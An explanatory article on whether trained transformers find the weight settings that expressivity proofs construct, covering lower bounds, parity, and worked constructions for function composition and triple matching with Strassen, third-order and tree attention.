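# Do trained transformers reach the solutions that expressivity proofs construct?

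## What an expressivity proof shows and what training must find

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of symbols and computes an output by repeatedly combining information from different positions. Almost every large language model is a transformer. Since about 2020, theorists have been working out which computational tasks transformers can and cannot do. Most of their results concern *expressivity*, or representability, which means whether any setting of the network's weights (the numbers that fix its behaviour) solves the task. To prove that a transformer can do a task, they often write down such a setting by hand.

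In practice, people train transformers instead of writing the weights by hand. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them using examples, and it may end at the solution in the proof, at a different solution, or at none. *Learnability* is the question of whether training with a feasible amount of data and compute finds weights that solve the task. Transformers can express solutions to some quite simple tasks that they seem unable to learn.

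### How a transformer computes and how it learns

The input is a string of n *tokens*, which in algorithmic tasks are usually single bits, digits or letters. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) sets out the standard definitions, in which the network adds a vector for each token's symbol to a vector for its position. The sum is the token's *embedding*, a vector of d numbers.

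An *attention head* then multiplies the vector at each position i by three learned matrices, which yields a query q<sub>i</sub>, a key k<sub>i</sub> and a value v<sub>i</sub>. The score between positions i and j is the dot product of one's query with the other's key, divided by the square root of the key's length. The softmax function converts the scores at position i into positive weights that add up to one, and the head outputs the average of the values under those weights:

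$$s_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{key}}}},\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{l=1}^{n}\exp(s_{il})},\qquad y_i=\sum_{j=1}^{n}\alpha_{ij}\,v_j .$$

Each score involves exactly two positions, a restriction that matters for tasks about triples. A layer runs several heads in parallel and adds their outputs to its input vectors. A small feed-forward network, the *multi-layer perceptron* (MLP), then processes each position separately, so only attention moves information between positions. The full transformer stacks several such layers and computes its answer from the final vector at one position, usually the last.

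Training starts from random weights and adjusts them by gradient descent. Each step runs the network on examples with known answers, computes a *loss* that measures how wrong the outputs are, and finds the gradient, the direction in weight space in which the loss rises fastest. It then moves the weights a small distance in the opposite direction, and the process repeats many thousands of times. The *seed* is the number that fixes the random initial weights and the order of the data. One run can solve the task while another that differs only in its seed fails, so a careful experimenter trains with several seeds and reports how many succeeded.

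### Constructions and lower bounds

A transformer can decide whether a string of n bits holds more ones than zeros by using an attention head whose query and key matrices are zero. Every score is then zero, so softmax gives each position the weight 1/n. If the value of each token is its own bit, the head outputs the fraction of ones, and the output step compares that fraction with one half. This is a complete *construction*, an explicit choice of weights with which a transformer solves the task. C-RASP, a small programming language whose programs compile into transformers, does all its counting the same way, as Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) explain in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*.

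A *lower bound* says that any model of a given kind that solves the task must have at least a certain size or depth. It is much harder to prove because it covers every setting of the weights. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow notes that proving P ≠ NP would require showing, among other things, that every possible set of neural-network weights fails on a problem like finding a large clique of mutual friends.

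A communication argument can show that a single attention layer cannot do a task, whatever its weights. Suppose two people each hold half of the tokens and want to compute the layer's output together. They need to exchange only as many bits as pass through the heads, which depends on the number of heads, the embedding dimension and the numerical precision. If the task requires more communication than that, no choice of weights lets the layer do it. *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2023) uses arguments of this type for sparse averaging, a task in which each token comes with a list of q positions and the network must output the average of the data stored there. The paper gives a construction, with embeddings whose dot product is large exactly when a position is on a token's list, and a matching lower bound. Leaving precision aside, an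 attention unit can do the task if and only if its embedding dimension is at least of the order of q. The paper's better-known result is that one attention unit can find pairs of numbers that sum to zero modulo M (Match2), but no single layer can find such triples (Match3) unless its number of heads or its embedding dimension grows polynomially with the length of the list.

Other limits come from circuit complexity. A transformer with a constant number of layers resembles a Boolean circuit of constant depth. Theorists make this comparison exact by building a small circuit for each step inside a layer and joining the circuits, as Kolaitis and Sengupta describe. If the transformer computes with about log n bits of precision, it can solve only problems in TC<sup>0</sup>, the class of problems that constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits solve with AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. When a task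 lies inside TC<sup>0</sup>, the bound leaves open whether a transformer can solve it, as Altabaa and colleagues point out.

### Length, size and precision

Nearly all of these theorems are asymptotic, meaning that they describe what happens as the input length n grows without limit. Sanford and colleagues study what transformers can do when their total size is n<sup>o(1)</sup>, which means it eventually falls below every fixed positive power of n. This may take a large n. For example, (log₂ n)² is n<sup>o(1)</sup> and √n is not, but (log₂ n)² is 100 and √n is 32 when n = 1,024, and √n becomes the larger of the two only past n = 65,536. An experiment on lists of a few dozen numbers may use lengths well below those at which an asymptotic lower bound takes effect, so a small model that succeeds there does not contradict the bound.

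The same paper treats the MLP as an arbitrary function on vectors of p-bit numbers, on the grounds that MLPs in real models are wide. For example, the largest GPT-3 had a context of 2,048 tokens and an attention embedding dimension of 128, but its MLPs were 12,288 units wide. The assumption makes a lower bound stronger, since the bound holds however powerful the MLP is. But a construction that uses it may rely on the MLP to compute something that a real one could compute only at great width, or that would be hard to learn by gradient descent.

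Numerical precision can determine whether a transformer can compute majority. The majority construction must distinguish 500/1001 from 501/1001, but both round to one half with eight binary digits after the point. With a fixed number of bits, a network cannot spread its attention evenly over arbitrarily long strings. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that softmax transformers of this kind stay inside AC<sup>0</sup>, a class of circuits without majority gates that provably cannot compute majority. With log n bits of precision, computing majority becomes easy.

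*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) gives a finer hierarchy, based on tracking the variables of a program. At fixed precision, softmax transformers can handle exactly those tasks in which the program writes each variable once. If only the averaging inside attention gets more bits, they can also handle some but not all of the tasks in which the program overwrites variables. With log n bits and *averaging hard attention*, an idealization of softmax that splits attention evenly among the top-scoring positions, they can handle every task in which a variable's new value may depend on its old one, as in x = x + 5. The order in which the hardware adds numbers also matters. The paper cites a proof that ordinary left-to-right floating-point summation lifts fixed-precision attention above the write-once level.

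### Limits that rest on a conjecture

Some of the limits are conditional. The most general finite state tracking, in which a program may also swap variables, belongs to NC<sup>1</sup>, the class of logarithmic-depth circuits whose gates take two inputs. Theorists believe but have not proved that TC<sup>0</sup> is strictly smaller than NC<sup>1</sup>. If it is, no constant-depth transformer with log n bits can track such swaps over arbitrary lengths.

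TC<sup>0</sup> ≠ NC<sup>1</sup> appears to remain unproven, although several other complexity conjectures were settled in late 2026. In October an OpenAI system refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, on which many other hardness results had relied, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). A catalogue on Fortnow's website, *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), lists proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture and of L = BPL from the same autumn, but nothing on TC<sup>0</sup> and NC<sup>1</sup>. In November Anthropic proved VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, but Fortnow judges in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the proof supplies no technique for separating the traditional complexity classes. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, also from November, still assumes TC<sup>0</sup> ≠ NC<sup>1</sup>.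 The communication arguments for single layers do not depend on any such conjecture.

### From limits to learnability

The history of parity, the task of deciding whether the number of ones in a string is odd, illustrates most of the difficulty. In 2020 Michael Hahn proved that, under certain assumptions, self-attention cannot compute parity at arbitrary lengths. The survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) gives these assumptions as Lipschitz continuity and bounded activations, which roughly prevent a small change inside the network from causing a large change in its output. For softmax attention, the idea is that changing one of n bits shifts an average by an amount on the order of 1/n, yet that change must reverse the answer. In the same year Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers on parity and modular counting and saw them fail on longer strings, which seemed to agree with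 the proof. But Hahn's theorem for softmax attention holds only under its assumptions and, as Sanford and colleagues observe, does not specify how large a transformer would have to be.

Theorists then constructed transformers for counter languages, nested brackets of bounded depth and finite automata, and from 2021 they could write these constructions in programming languages, first RASP and later C-RASP. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* includes an eight-layer construction for counting modulo any prime, which covers parity (counting modulo two), with averaging hard attention and log n bits. Training does not find this solution, and when Altabaa and colleagues trained small transformers on parity, the networks failed to fit even their training data. If the only problem were length generalization, the ability to answer correctly on inputs longer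 than any in training, the networks could still have fit that data. They take the failure as a sign of an optimization obstacle.

So a construction does not guarantee that training will find it. Softmax transformers can express the write-once tasks at every length, even at fixed precision, but in the same state-tracking study's experiments they still failed to generalize to longer sequences.

A failed training run also doesn't prove that no solution exists. *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (2026) gives an example with a shallow transformer that must recognize the paper's "occurrence language". Updating the attention weights once and then training the output layer provably fails for some target symbol, and so does training either part alone. The same network learns the task if only the schedule changes, so that the output layer is trained both before and after the single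 attention update. The proof assumes a heavily simplified transformer and a loss averaged over the whole distribution instead of a finite sample.

Theorists have since begun to prove results about learnability directly, some positive and some negative. *Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn a Class of Teacher Models* (2026) identifies target networks that gradient descent recovers. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) shows that, for long enough inputs, a randomly initialized transformer almost surely has many strings on which flipping any single bit leaves the answer unchanged. Parity has no such string, and the paper concludes that it is unlearnable at sufficient length. The gap between what transformers can express and what they can learn persists with chain of thought, in which the model writes intermediate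 tokens and reads them back. With polynomially many such tokens, a transformer can in principle solve every problem in P, but *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) shows that, given standard position encodings and a finite alphabet, what it can learn in a way that carries over to longer inputs stays within TC<sup>0</sup>.

One attempt turns constructions themselves into learnability results. Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2026), in *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity*, consider an idealized learner that draws all its weights at random and keeps the first draw that labels every training example correctly. Suppose each weight can take Q values and a C-RASP construction fits inside the larger network once M of the weights satisfy certain constraints, with the others free. A random draw then contains the construction with probability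 at least Q<sup>−M</sup>, and the learner's error falls below ε with probability at least 1 − δ once the number of examples N satisfies

$$N\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\Big(M\log Q+3\log\frac{2}{\delta}\Big).$$

For a fixed small program, M grows like depth times width, while the number of weights grows like depth times width squared. Learning a short program therefore takes fewer examples than the number of weights would suggest. The bound limits the number of examples but not the computing time. The learner might need something like Q<sup>M</sup> draws, which no one could run, and gradient descent searches in an entirely different way.

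### Three ways for training to end

A network that fits its training data may have learned the algorithm constructed in the proof, another correct algorithm, or a *shortcut*, a rule that gives right answers on the training distribution without carrying out any algorithm for the task. The majority task can illustrate all three.

A network that averages the bits evenly and compares the result with one half has found the proof's construction. Another network could give each 1 an attention score of ln 2 and each 0 a score of 0. If k of the n bits are 1s, they receive a total attention weight of 2k/(n + k), which exceeds two thirds exactly when k is more than half of n. With a threshold of two thirds, this network is correct on every string, though its attention pattern differs from the proof's.

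A network could learn a shortcut if its training strings of 101 bits came from a generator that first picks a bias, either 10% or 90% ones, and then draws each bit independently. A network that takes the majority of only the first eleven bits will be right on more than 99.9% of new strings from that generator. Its in-distribution accuracy, meaning accuracy on new examples drawn in the same way as the training data, would therefore look the same as that of the two correct networks. On strings of fair coin flips, it will be right about 61% of the time.

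Comparing the trained weights with the proof's weights entry by entry also does not settle whether training found the construction. Multiplying every query by an invertible matrix and every key by the transpose of that matrix's inverse leaves all the attention scores unchanged. Infinitely many sets of weights therefore implement the same construction, and a training run that reached it would almost never produce the particular matrices in the proof.

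## The constructed solutions for function composition and triple matching

Theorists have proved that one small layer of standard softmax attention cannot compose two functions or find triples of numbers that sum to zero, whatever its weights. Layers that score triples of tokens instead of pairs can do both, and the proofs give the weights explicitly.

### The tasks

Composing functions means looking something up and using the answer for a second lookup. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, give the example of a prompt stating that Frédéric Chopin's father was Nicolas Chopin and that Nicolas Chopin was born on April 15, 1771. The question is when Frédéric's father was born.

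In the formal task, the functions g and h each map the numbers from 1 to n to numbers in the same range, x is a number in that range, and the answer is h(g(x)). *Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Urrutia and colleagues, 2025) presents the input as 2n + 1 tokens φ(1), …, φ(2n + 1). The first n tokens hold g(1), …, g(n), the next n hold h(1), …, h(n), and the last holds x. The output at the last token must lie within 0.5 of h(g(x)), so that rounding gives the answer.

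In the matching tasks, the input is a list of numbers p<sub>1</sub>, …, p<sub>n</sub> and a modulus m, and every position gets its own label:

$$\text{Match2}_i=1 \iff \exists j:\; p_i+p_j\equiv 0 \pmod m,$$

$$\text{Match3}_i=1 \iff \exists j,k:\; p_i+p_j+p_k\equiv 0 \pmod m.$$

The positions may coincide, so a 0 would always form a triple with itself. Kozachinskiy and colleagues therefore exclude 0 from the input in their proofs.

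They also introduce *binary relation composition*, where the input is two r × r tables A and B of zeros and ones, encoded as n = r² tokens, one for each cell. The label of cell (i, j) is 1 if some l has A<sub>il</sub> = B<sub>lj</sub> = 1. If both tables record who has written a paper with whom, the labels show who shares a co-author. A harder variant, *quotient binary relation composition*, also gives every element a colour. The label of cell (i, j) is then 1 if two different elements l and l′ of the same colour have A<sub>il</sub> = B<sub>l′j</sub> = 1. If the colours are universities, the label shows whether researchers i and j have different co-authors at the same university.

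### Why one small standard layer fails

A head at the last token computes its query from x. The relevant entry of h is number g(x), but g(x) is available only after the layer's attention step, so the query cannot select that entry. The head would have to copy the whole table of h, and the MLP would then have to extract the entry.

Peng and colleagues make this precise with a communication problem involving three people. Faye knows the table of h, Grace knows the table of g, and Xavier must announce h(g(x)). All three know x. Grace can send Xavier as much as she likes, but Faye must write her message to Xavier without hearing from Grace. There are n<sup>n</sup> possible tables for h, so if Faye's message has fewer than n log₂ n bits, at least two tables lead to the same message. Those tables differ at some entry z, and whenever g(x) = z, Xavier cannot tell which answer is right.

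A transformer layer would give the three of them a cheap way to do this. The output of a head at the last token is a ratio of two sums over tokens, and each sum splits by owner:

$$y=\frac{F+G+X}{F'+G'+X'}$$

Here F is the sum of Faye's value vectors, each multiplied by the exponential of its score, and F′ is the sum of the exponentials alone. The other letters are the same sums for Grace and Xavier. F has d numbers and F′ is one number, so with H heads and p bits per number, Faye needs to send only H(d + 1)p bits. A layer with H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n therefore cannot be right on every input.

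If the layer falls short by R bits, it gives the wrong answer for at least a fraction R/(3n log₂ n) of random functions and queries. This lower bound never exceeds one third, so the theorem is compatible with a layer that is usually right. One head with d = 16 and 32-bit numbers passes 544 bits, so the theorem rules out error-free composition by that head only when n is at least 85.

The proof barely uses the function g. Peng and colleagues point out that the same reasoning applies to a long list of birthplaces followed by "where was Einstein born?", as long as the model must produce the answer at the last token. The last token's query does not contain the name, so even a single lookup fails.

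For Match3, Sanford and colleagues show that if the modulus is at least N + 1, a layer fails on lists of length N, for large enough N, when the product of its number of heads, embedding dimension and precision is at most a constant times N/log log N. Their proof uses *set disjointness*, a problem in which Alice and Bob each hold a string of s bits and want to know whether both strings have a 1 at the same position. Any method that never errs requires them to exchange at least s bits.

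Kozachinskiy and colleagues, for their own proof, encode the disjointness problem as an instance of Match3. For s ≥ 2, the list has 2s + 1 numbers, the modulus is m = 4s, and the first number is 1. Alice writes the next s numbers, and her i-th number is 2i if her i-th bit is 1 and 1 otherwise. Bob writes the last s numbers, and his i-th number is m − 1 − 2i if his i-th bit is 1 and 1 otherwise. If both have a 1 at place i, then 1 + 2i + (m − 1 − 2i) = m, so the first number belongs to a triple. No other triple that includes the first number sums to a multiple of m. Computing the label at the first token therefore solves the disjointness problem, so the layer has to carry about s bits from one half of the list to the other.

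Triple matching is hard for one layer only if the modulus m grows with the length of the list. If m stays fixed, one head with an embedding of dimension m can give each residue its own coordinate and average over all positions. The average shows which residues occur, and an MLP whose size depends only on m can then compute every label. One layer can also compose functions if it is wide enough to carry the whole table of h. A layer that succeeds on short inputs may therefore just be copying the whole input into the MLP.

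### The same limits with unlimited precision

A communication argument counts bits, so it does not apply if each number can hold arbitrarily many bits. With unlimited precision and an unrestricted MLP, one layer could compute anything, because attention could pack the whole input into the digits of a single number. Kozachinskiy and colleagues therefore limit the MLP rather than the precision. They define the size of a layer as the largest of its number of heads, embedding dimension and number of parameters in the output MLP.

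The proof uses the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension from learning theory. A family of yes-or-no functions *shatters* a set of inputs if every way of assigning yes or no to those inputs matches some function in the family. The family's VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters. Splitting a task's input tokens into two groups produces such a family, because each setting of the second group turns the task into a function of the first. The task's *splitting VC dimension* is the largest VC dimension that any split produces.

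For function composition, we fix x = 1 and ask only whether h(g(1)) = 1. The first group is the token g(1), and the second is the table of h. We can produce any pattern of yes and no over the n possible values of g(1) by setting h(i) = 1 where the pattern has yes and h(i) = 2 where it has no. For example, with n = 3, h = (1, 2, 1) gives yes, no, yes. The splitting VC dimension is therefore at least n. For Match3, the encoding with Alice and Bob shows that it is at least (n − 1)/2. The inputs to shatter are Alice's strings with a single 1, and Bob's string is the pattern.

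A small layer cannot reach a VC dimension this large. The second group of tokens affects each head only through d + 1 numbers, its contributions to the numerator and denominator, so it affects the whole layer through H(d + 1) numbers. Even if these numbers could take any real values, the layer would compute its output from them with a limited number of additions, multiplications, divisions and comparisons, because the exponentials are already included in the contributions. A standard theorem bounds the VC dimension of such a family by a polynomial in the number of parameters and operations. A layer of size n<sup>o(1)</sup> therefore has VC dimension n<sup>o(1)</sup>, which contradicts the value of n or (n − 1)/2. The argument does not depend on the precision of the numbers.

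The theorem shows only that the size must be at least some fixed power of the splitting VC dimension. It doesn't give a specific threshold, so Peng and colleagues' inequality is easier to check for a particular trained model.

### Two standard layers compose two functions

A second layer removes the obstacle, because the network can use the result of the first lookup as the query for the next. One head per layer is enough. In the first layer, let the query at the last token be (2x, −1) and the key at position j be (j, j²). Their dot product is

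$$2xj-j^2=x^2-(x-j)^2 .$$

The x² term is the same for every j, so it doesn't affect the softmax, and the score peaks at j = x. Multiplying the score by a large constant puts nearly all the attention there. If the value at position j is φ(j), the head returns g(x). The second layer does the same with the query (2g(x), −1) and the keys (k − n, (k − n)²). Its score peaks at k = n + g(x), where the token holds h(g(x)).

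With n = 3, g = (2, 3, 1), h = (3, 1, 2) and x = 1, the tokens are 2, 3, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1. In the first layer, the seventh token attends to position 1 and reads 2, which is g(1). In the second layer, it attends to position 3 + 2 = 5 and reads 1, which is h(g(1)).

Another two-layer solution works in the opposite order. In the first layer, each token g(i) in the table of g looks up h(g(i)) in the table of h, so the first three positions hold h(g(1)), h(g(2)) and h(g(3)), which are 1, 2 and 3. In the second layer, the last token reads h(g(x)) from position x. If tokens can attend only to earlier tokens, this works only when the prompt lists h before g. Both solutions are exact and use one head per layer, so a test for one could miss a network that has learned the other.

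Match3 is probably harder for deep networks. Sanford and colleagues conjecture that at least one of the width, depth, embedding dimension or precision of any standard transformer that solves it must grow polynomially with the length of the list. They find small constructions for easier versions. If a number's two partners must be adjacent, two layers with an embedding dimension of 3 suffice. The first layer adds neighbouring numbers and the second runs Match2 on the sums. For relation composition, Kozachinskiy and colleagues see no apparent solution with any constant number of standard layers. Longer chains of lookups, such as k-hop induction, require more depth. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) extends the communication argument to decoders with L layers.

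### Attention that scores triples

One standard head solves Match2, and its construction shows what is missing for triples. Turn each number into an angle θ<sub>i</sub> = 2πp<sub>i</sub>/m. Sanford and colleagues give the pair (i, j) the score

$$c\cos(\theta_i+\theta_j)=c\,(\cos\theta_i\cos\theta_j-\sin\theta_i\sin\theta_j),$$

which is a dot product of two short vectors and reaches its maximum exactly when p<sub>i</sub> + p<sub>j</sub> is a multiple of m. An extra blank token can take the attention of numbers that have no partner. The constant c must be large, because the cosine at the nearest miss is lower by only about 20/m².

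For three numbers, the cosine of θ<sub>i</sub> + θ<sub>j</sub> + θ<sub>k</sub> expands into four products, each with one factor from each token. A dot product of two vectors cannot express that. *Third-order attention*, which Clift and colleagues introduced as 2-simplicial attention, can. It gives each token three vectors a, b and c, and the score of a triple of positions is

$$T_{ijk}=\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\sum_{l=1}^{d}a_{il}\,b_{jl}\,c_{kl}.$$

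Softmax then runs over all pairs (j, k), and the output combines two value vectors v<sub>j</sub> and w<sub>k</sub> by multiplying them entry by entry, written ⊙:

$$\alpha_{ijk}=\frac{\exp(T_{ijk})}{\sum_{j',k'}\exp(T_{ij'k'})},\qquad y_i=\sum_{j,k}\alpha_{ijk}\,(v_j\odot w_k).$$

Sanford and colleagues prove that a single head of this kind solves Match3, but it requires a lot of computation because a list of 1,000 tokens has a billion triples. *Fast and Simplex* (Roy, Chou and colleagues, 2025) uses third-order attention in language models and restricts each token to a window of 512 positions for one key and 32 for the other. It also replaces the three-way product with a sum of 3 × 3 determinants, because common position encodings work by rotation and determinants do not change when the same rotation acts on all three vectors. One head of dimension 7 with these scores also solves Match3.

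*Strassen attention*, the mechanism that Kozachinskiy and colleagues propose, keeps the softmax over pairs and the product of values but builds the score from ordinary dot products:

$$S_{ijk}=\frac{a_i\cdot b_j+b_j\cdot c_k+c_k\cdot a_i}{\sqrt d}.$$

The exponential of this sum is a product of three factors, each depending on only two of the positions. These factors form n × n matrices X, Y and Z, with X<sub>ij</sub> = exp(a<sub>i</sub> · b<sub>j</sub>/√d) and the other two defined likewise. The softmax denominator for token i is then the i-th diagonal entry of XYZ. Each coordinate of the numerator is a diagonal entry of a similar product in which Y also includes the values. A layer therefore takes about as much computation as d matrix multiplications. The name refers to Volker Strassen's fast method for multiplying matrices.

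Kozachinskiy and colleagues give 2.372 as the exponent of the best known matrix multiplication algorithm. An OpenAI result listed in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) has since lowered it to 2.25. According to Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), OpenAI then proved that arithmetic circuits cannot do better. These results make little difference to anyone training a network. *Poly-Attention* (Chakrabarti, Pitassi and Alman, 2026) notes that practical code uses either Strassen's original algorithm, with an exponent of about 2.81, or the straightforward cubic method.

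Third-order attention can simulate Strassen attention if its vectors are three times as long. Each pairwise product a<sub>il</sub>b<sub>jl</sub> becomes a three-way product when the third token supplies a constant 1, and the other two dot products work the same way. The constructions that follow therefore apply to both mechanisms.

### Composition in one Strassen layer

The score at the last token should be highest when j = x and k = n + g(x). Two squared differences achieve this. The first, (φ(i) − j)², is zero when j is the position that token i names. The second, (φ(j) − (k − n))², is zero when k is the position in the table of h that token j names. Each involves only two tokens, and each expands into a dot product:

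$$-(\varphi(i)-j)^2=(\varphi(i)^2,\,2\varphi(i),\,-1)\cdot(-1,\,j,\,j^2),$$

$$-(\varphi(j)-(k-n))^2=(\varphi(j)^2,\,2\varphi(j),\,-1)\cdot(-1,\,k-n,\,(k-n)^2).$$

Kozachinskiy and colleagues stack these into vectors of length six and multiply them all by n:

$$\begin{aligned}a_i&=n\,(\varphi(i)^2,\;2\varphi(i),\;-1,\;0,\;0,\;0)\\ b_j&=n\,(-1,\;j,\;j^2,\;\varphi(j)^2,\;2\varphi(j),\;-1)\\ c_k&=n\,(0,\;0,\;0,\;-1,\;k-n,\;(k-n)^2)\end{aligned}$$

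The product of a<sub>i</sub> and b<sub>j</sub> gives the first square, and the product of b<sub>j</sub> and c<sub>k</sub> gives the second. The product of c<sub>k</sub> and a<sub>i</sub> is zero. The score is

$$S_{ijk}=-\frac{n^2}{\sqrt 6}\Big[(\varphi(i)-j)^2+(\varphi(j)-(k-n))^2\Big].$$

The attention score is zero for the right pair and at most −n²/√6 for every other pair. Token j contributes a value of 1 and token k contributes φ(k), so the head outputs a weighted average of φ(k) in which the right answer gets most of the weight.

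In the example with g = (2, 3, 1), h = (3, 1, 2) and x = 1, the query is the seventh token and each unit inside the bracket lowers the score by 9/√6 ≈ 3.67. The correct pair is j = 1 and k = 5.

| j | k | Value of the bracket | Attention weight | φ(k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 0.928 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.024 | 3 |
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 0.024 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 0.024 | 2 |
| all other pairs | | 2 or more | 0.001 in total | |

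The weighted average is about 1.09, which rounds to the correct answer, 1. The error shrinks very quickly as n grows. At n = 10, a pair with a bracket of 1 has about 2 × 10<sup>−18</sup> times the weight of the right pair.

The proof's construction uses much sharper attention than the task requires. At n = 30, each unit in the bracket lowers the attention score by 900/√6 ≈ 367, but lowering it by 6 would be enough to keep the output within 0.5 of the right answer. A trained network could carry out the same algorithm with scores about sixty times smaller than those in the proof.

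### Match3 in one Strassen layer

Since every number lies between 1 and m − 1, three of them can sum to a multiple of m only if the sum is m or 2m. The construction uses one head for each target Σ. The score should be highest when p<sub>i</sub> + p<sub>j</sub> + p<sub>k</sub> is closest to Σ, which suggests minus the square of the difference. Writing u<sub>i</sub> = p<sub>i</sub> − Σ/3 spreads the target evenly over the three tokens:

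$$-(p_i+p_j+p_k-\Sigma)^2=-(u_i+u_j+u_k)^2=-u_i^2-u_j^2-u_k^2-2u_iu_j-2u_ju_k-2u_ku_i .$$

No term involves more than two tokens, so the three dot products can share them out. Kozachinskiy and colleagues use vectors of length eight with

$$\begin{aligned}a_i\cdot b_j&=n^4\left(-2u_iu_j-u_i^2\right)\\ b_j\cdot c_k&=n^4\left(-2u_ju_k-u_j^2-u_k^2+\tfrac{j}{n^2}+\tfrac{k}{n^3}\right)\\ c_k\cdot a_i&=n^4\left(-2u_ku_i\right)\end{aligned}$$

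and the score becomes

$$S_{ijk}=\frac{n^4}{\sqrt 8}\left[-(p_i+p_j+p_k-\Sigma)^2+\frac{jn+k}{n^3}\right].$$

The fraction breaks ties. It differs for every pair (j, k) and is too small to outweigh a difference of 1 in the square, so one pair always has the highest score. Softmax weights always sum to 1, so when no pair matches the target exactly, the head still returns the closest one. The head therefore passes on p<sub>j</sub> and p<sub>k</sub> so that the output MLP can check whether they and p<sub>i</sub> sum to Σ.

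Let m = 10 and the list be (1, 2, 7, 5). The numbers 1, 2 and 7 sum to 10, so their labels are 1. The label of 5 is 0 because no two numbers in the list sum to 5 or 15, even if the same number is used twice.

For the number 1, two pairs have a squared term of zero in the head with Σ = 10. They are at positions (2, 3) and (3, 2) and hold the same two numbers in opposite orders. Their tie-breaks are 11/64 and 14/64. The second pair gets about 0.986 of the attention, and the MLP receives a sum of 10 and accepts.

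For the number 5, no pair brings the square to zero and three pairs miss by one:

| Positions (j, k) | Sum | Score inside the bracket |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 1) | 5 + 5 + 1 = 11 | −1 + 17/64 |
| (2, 2) | 5 + 2 + 2 = 9 | −1 + 10/64 |
| (1, 4) | 5 + 1 + 5 = 11 | −1 + 8/64 |

The pair (4, 1) gets more than 0.9999 of the attention. The MLP receives a sum of 11 and must reject it. The head with Σ = 20 returns 5 + 7 + 7 = 19, which is also close to its target but not equal to it. If the MLP accepted any sum within 1.5 of the target, both heads' sums would give the 5 the wrong label.

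Without the tie-break, the three near-misses would share the attention equally. The average of 11, 9 and 11 is 10⅓, so an MLP that accepts any sum within 0.5 of the target would label the 5 as part of a triple, although no such triple exists.

### Relations

Strassen attention solves relation composition in much the same way. The token for cell (i, j) must attend to a cell (i, l) in A and a cell (l, j) in B that both contain a 1. Squared differences in the score penalize a pair of cells unless the first cell's row is i, the second cell's column is j, and the first cell's column equals the second cell's row. The score also includes the two cells' entries, so its maximum is 2 if such cells exist and at most 1 if they do not, apart from a small tie-breaking term. Each of the three dot products contributes one of these squared differences, whereas function composition needed only two.

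*Triangular attention*, an earlier mechanism for tabular inputs, has this search built in. The token for cell (i, j) scores only pairs of cells of the form (i, l) and (l, j), and one head solves relation composition. In the quotient version, the two middle elements differ, and Kozachinskiy and colleagues prove that no single layer of size n<sup>o(1)</sup> can solve it, even with both standard and triangular heads. Strassen attention can solve it by comparing the colours of the two middle elements instead of the elements themselves and adding a small bonus when the elements differ.

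### Tree-attention and longer compositions

The Strassen construction for composing functions never uses the product of c<sub>k</sub> and a<sub>i</sub>, so an attention mechanism can drop that term. Chakrabarti and colleagues define a class of mechanisms according to which dot products appear in the score. Each mechanism corresponds to a graph with a point for each token in the score and a line for each dot product. The graph for Strassen attention is a triangle. If the graph has no closed loop, they call the mechanism *tree-attention*. The simplest case beyond standard attention has the score a<sub>i</sub> · b<sub>j</sub> + b<sub>j</sub> · c<sub>k</sub>, and a single head with this score can compose two functions.

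Dropping the third product also makes the computation cheaper. With no term that links i and k, the sum over k can come first. For every j, one pass computes

$$R_j=\sum_k \exp(b_j\cdot c_k)\,w_k,$$

and a second pass adds up exp(a<sub>i</sub> · b<sub>j</sub>)(v<sub>j</sub> ⊙ R<sub>j</sub>) over j. The denominator works the same way without the values. Each pass looks at n² pairs, as standard attention does, and no step runs over triples. In timing tests by Chakrabarti and colleagues, tree-attention took about 1.3 times as long as standard attention.

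Composing t functions requires a chain of dot products that links t + 1 tokens. The score uses one squared difference for each lookup, and a single head computes the result in time proportional to t³n².

Strassen and third-order attention do not extend in this way. The composition f<sub>3</sub>(f<sub>2</sub>(f<sub>1</sub>(x))) depends on four tokens, x and one entry from each table, but a head that scores triples covers only three, the query and two others. Chakrabarti and colleagues use a communication argument to prove that, at bounded precision, either mechanism needs more than n<sup>1−o(1)</sup> heads, nearly one for every entry in a table.

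They also argue that no mechanism outside the tree class can run in quadratic time once the entries of its query and key vectors are large enough. That claim is less secure than the limits on what the mechanisms can express. Much of it assumes the strong exponential-time hypothesis (SETH), which was refuted along with the exponential-time hypothesis in October 2026, as Lance Fortnow reported on Computational Complexity. The proof for Strassen attention instead relies on the conjecture that no algorithm substantially improves on the best known one for Max-2SAT, the problem of satisfying as many two-variable clauses as possible.

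The Match3 construction does not carry over to tree-attention because its square contains the cross terms u<sub>i</sub>u<sub>j</sub>, u<sub>j</sub>u<sub>k</sub> and u<sub>k</sub>u<sub>i</sub>, which form a triangle, not a tree. Removing any one of them would make the score depend on more than the sum.

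## Designing a test that only the intended algorithm passes

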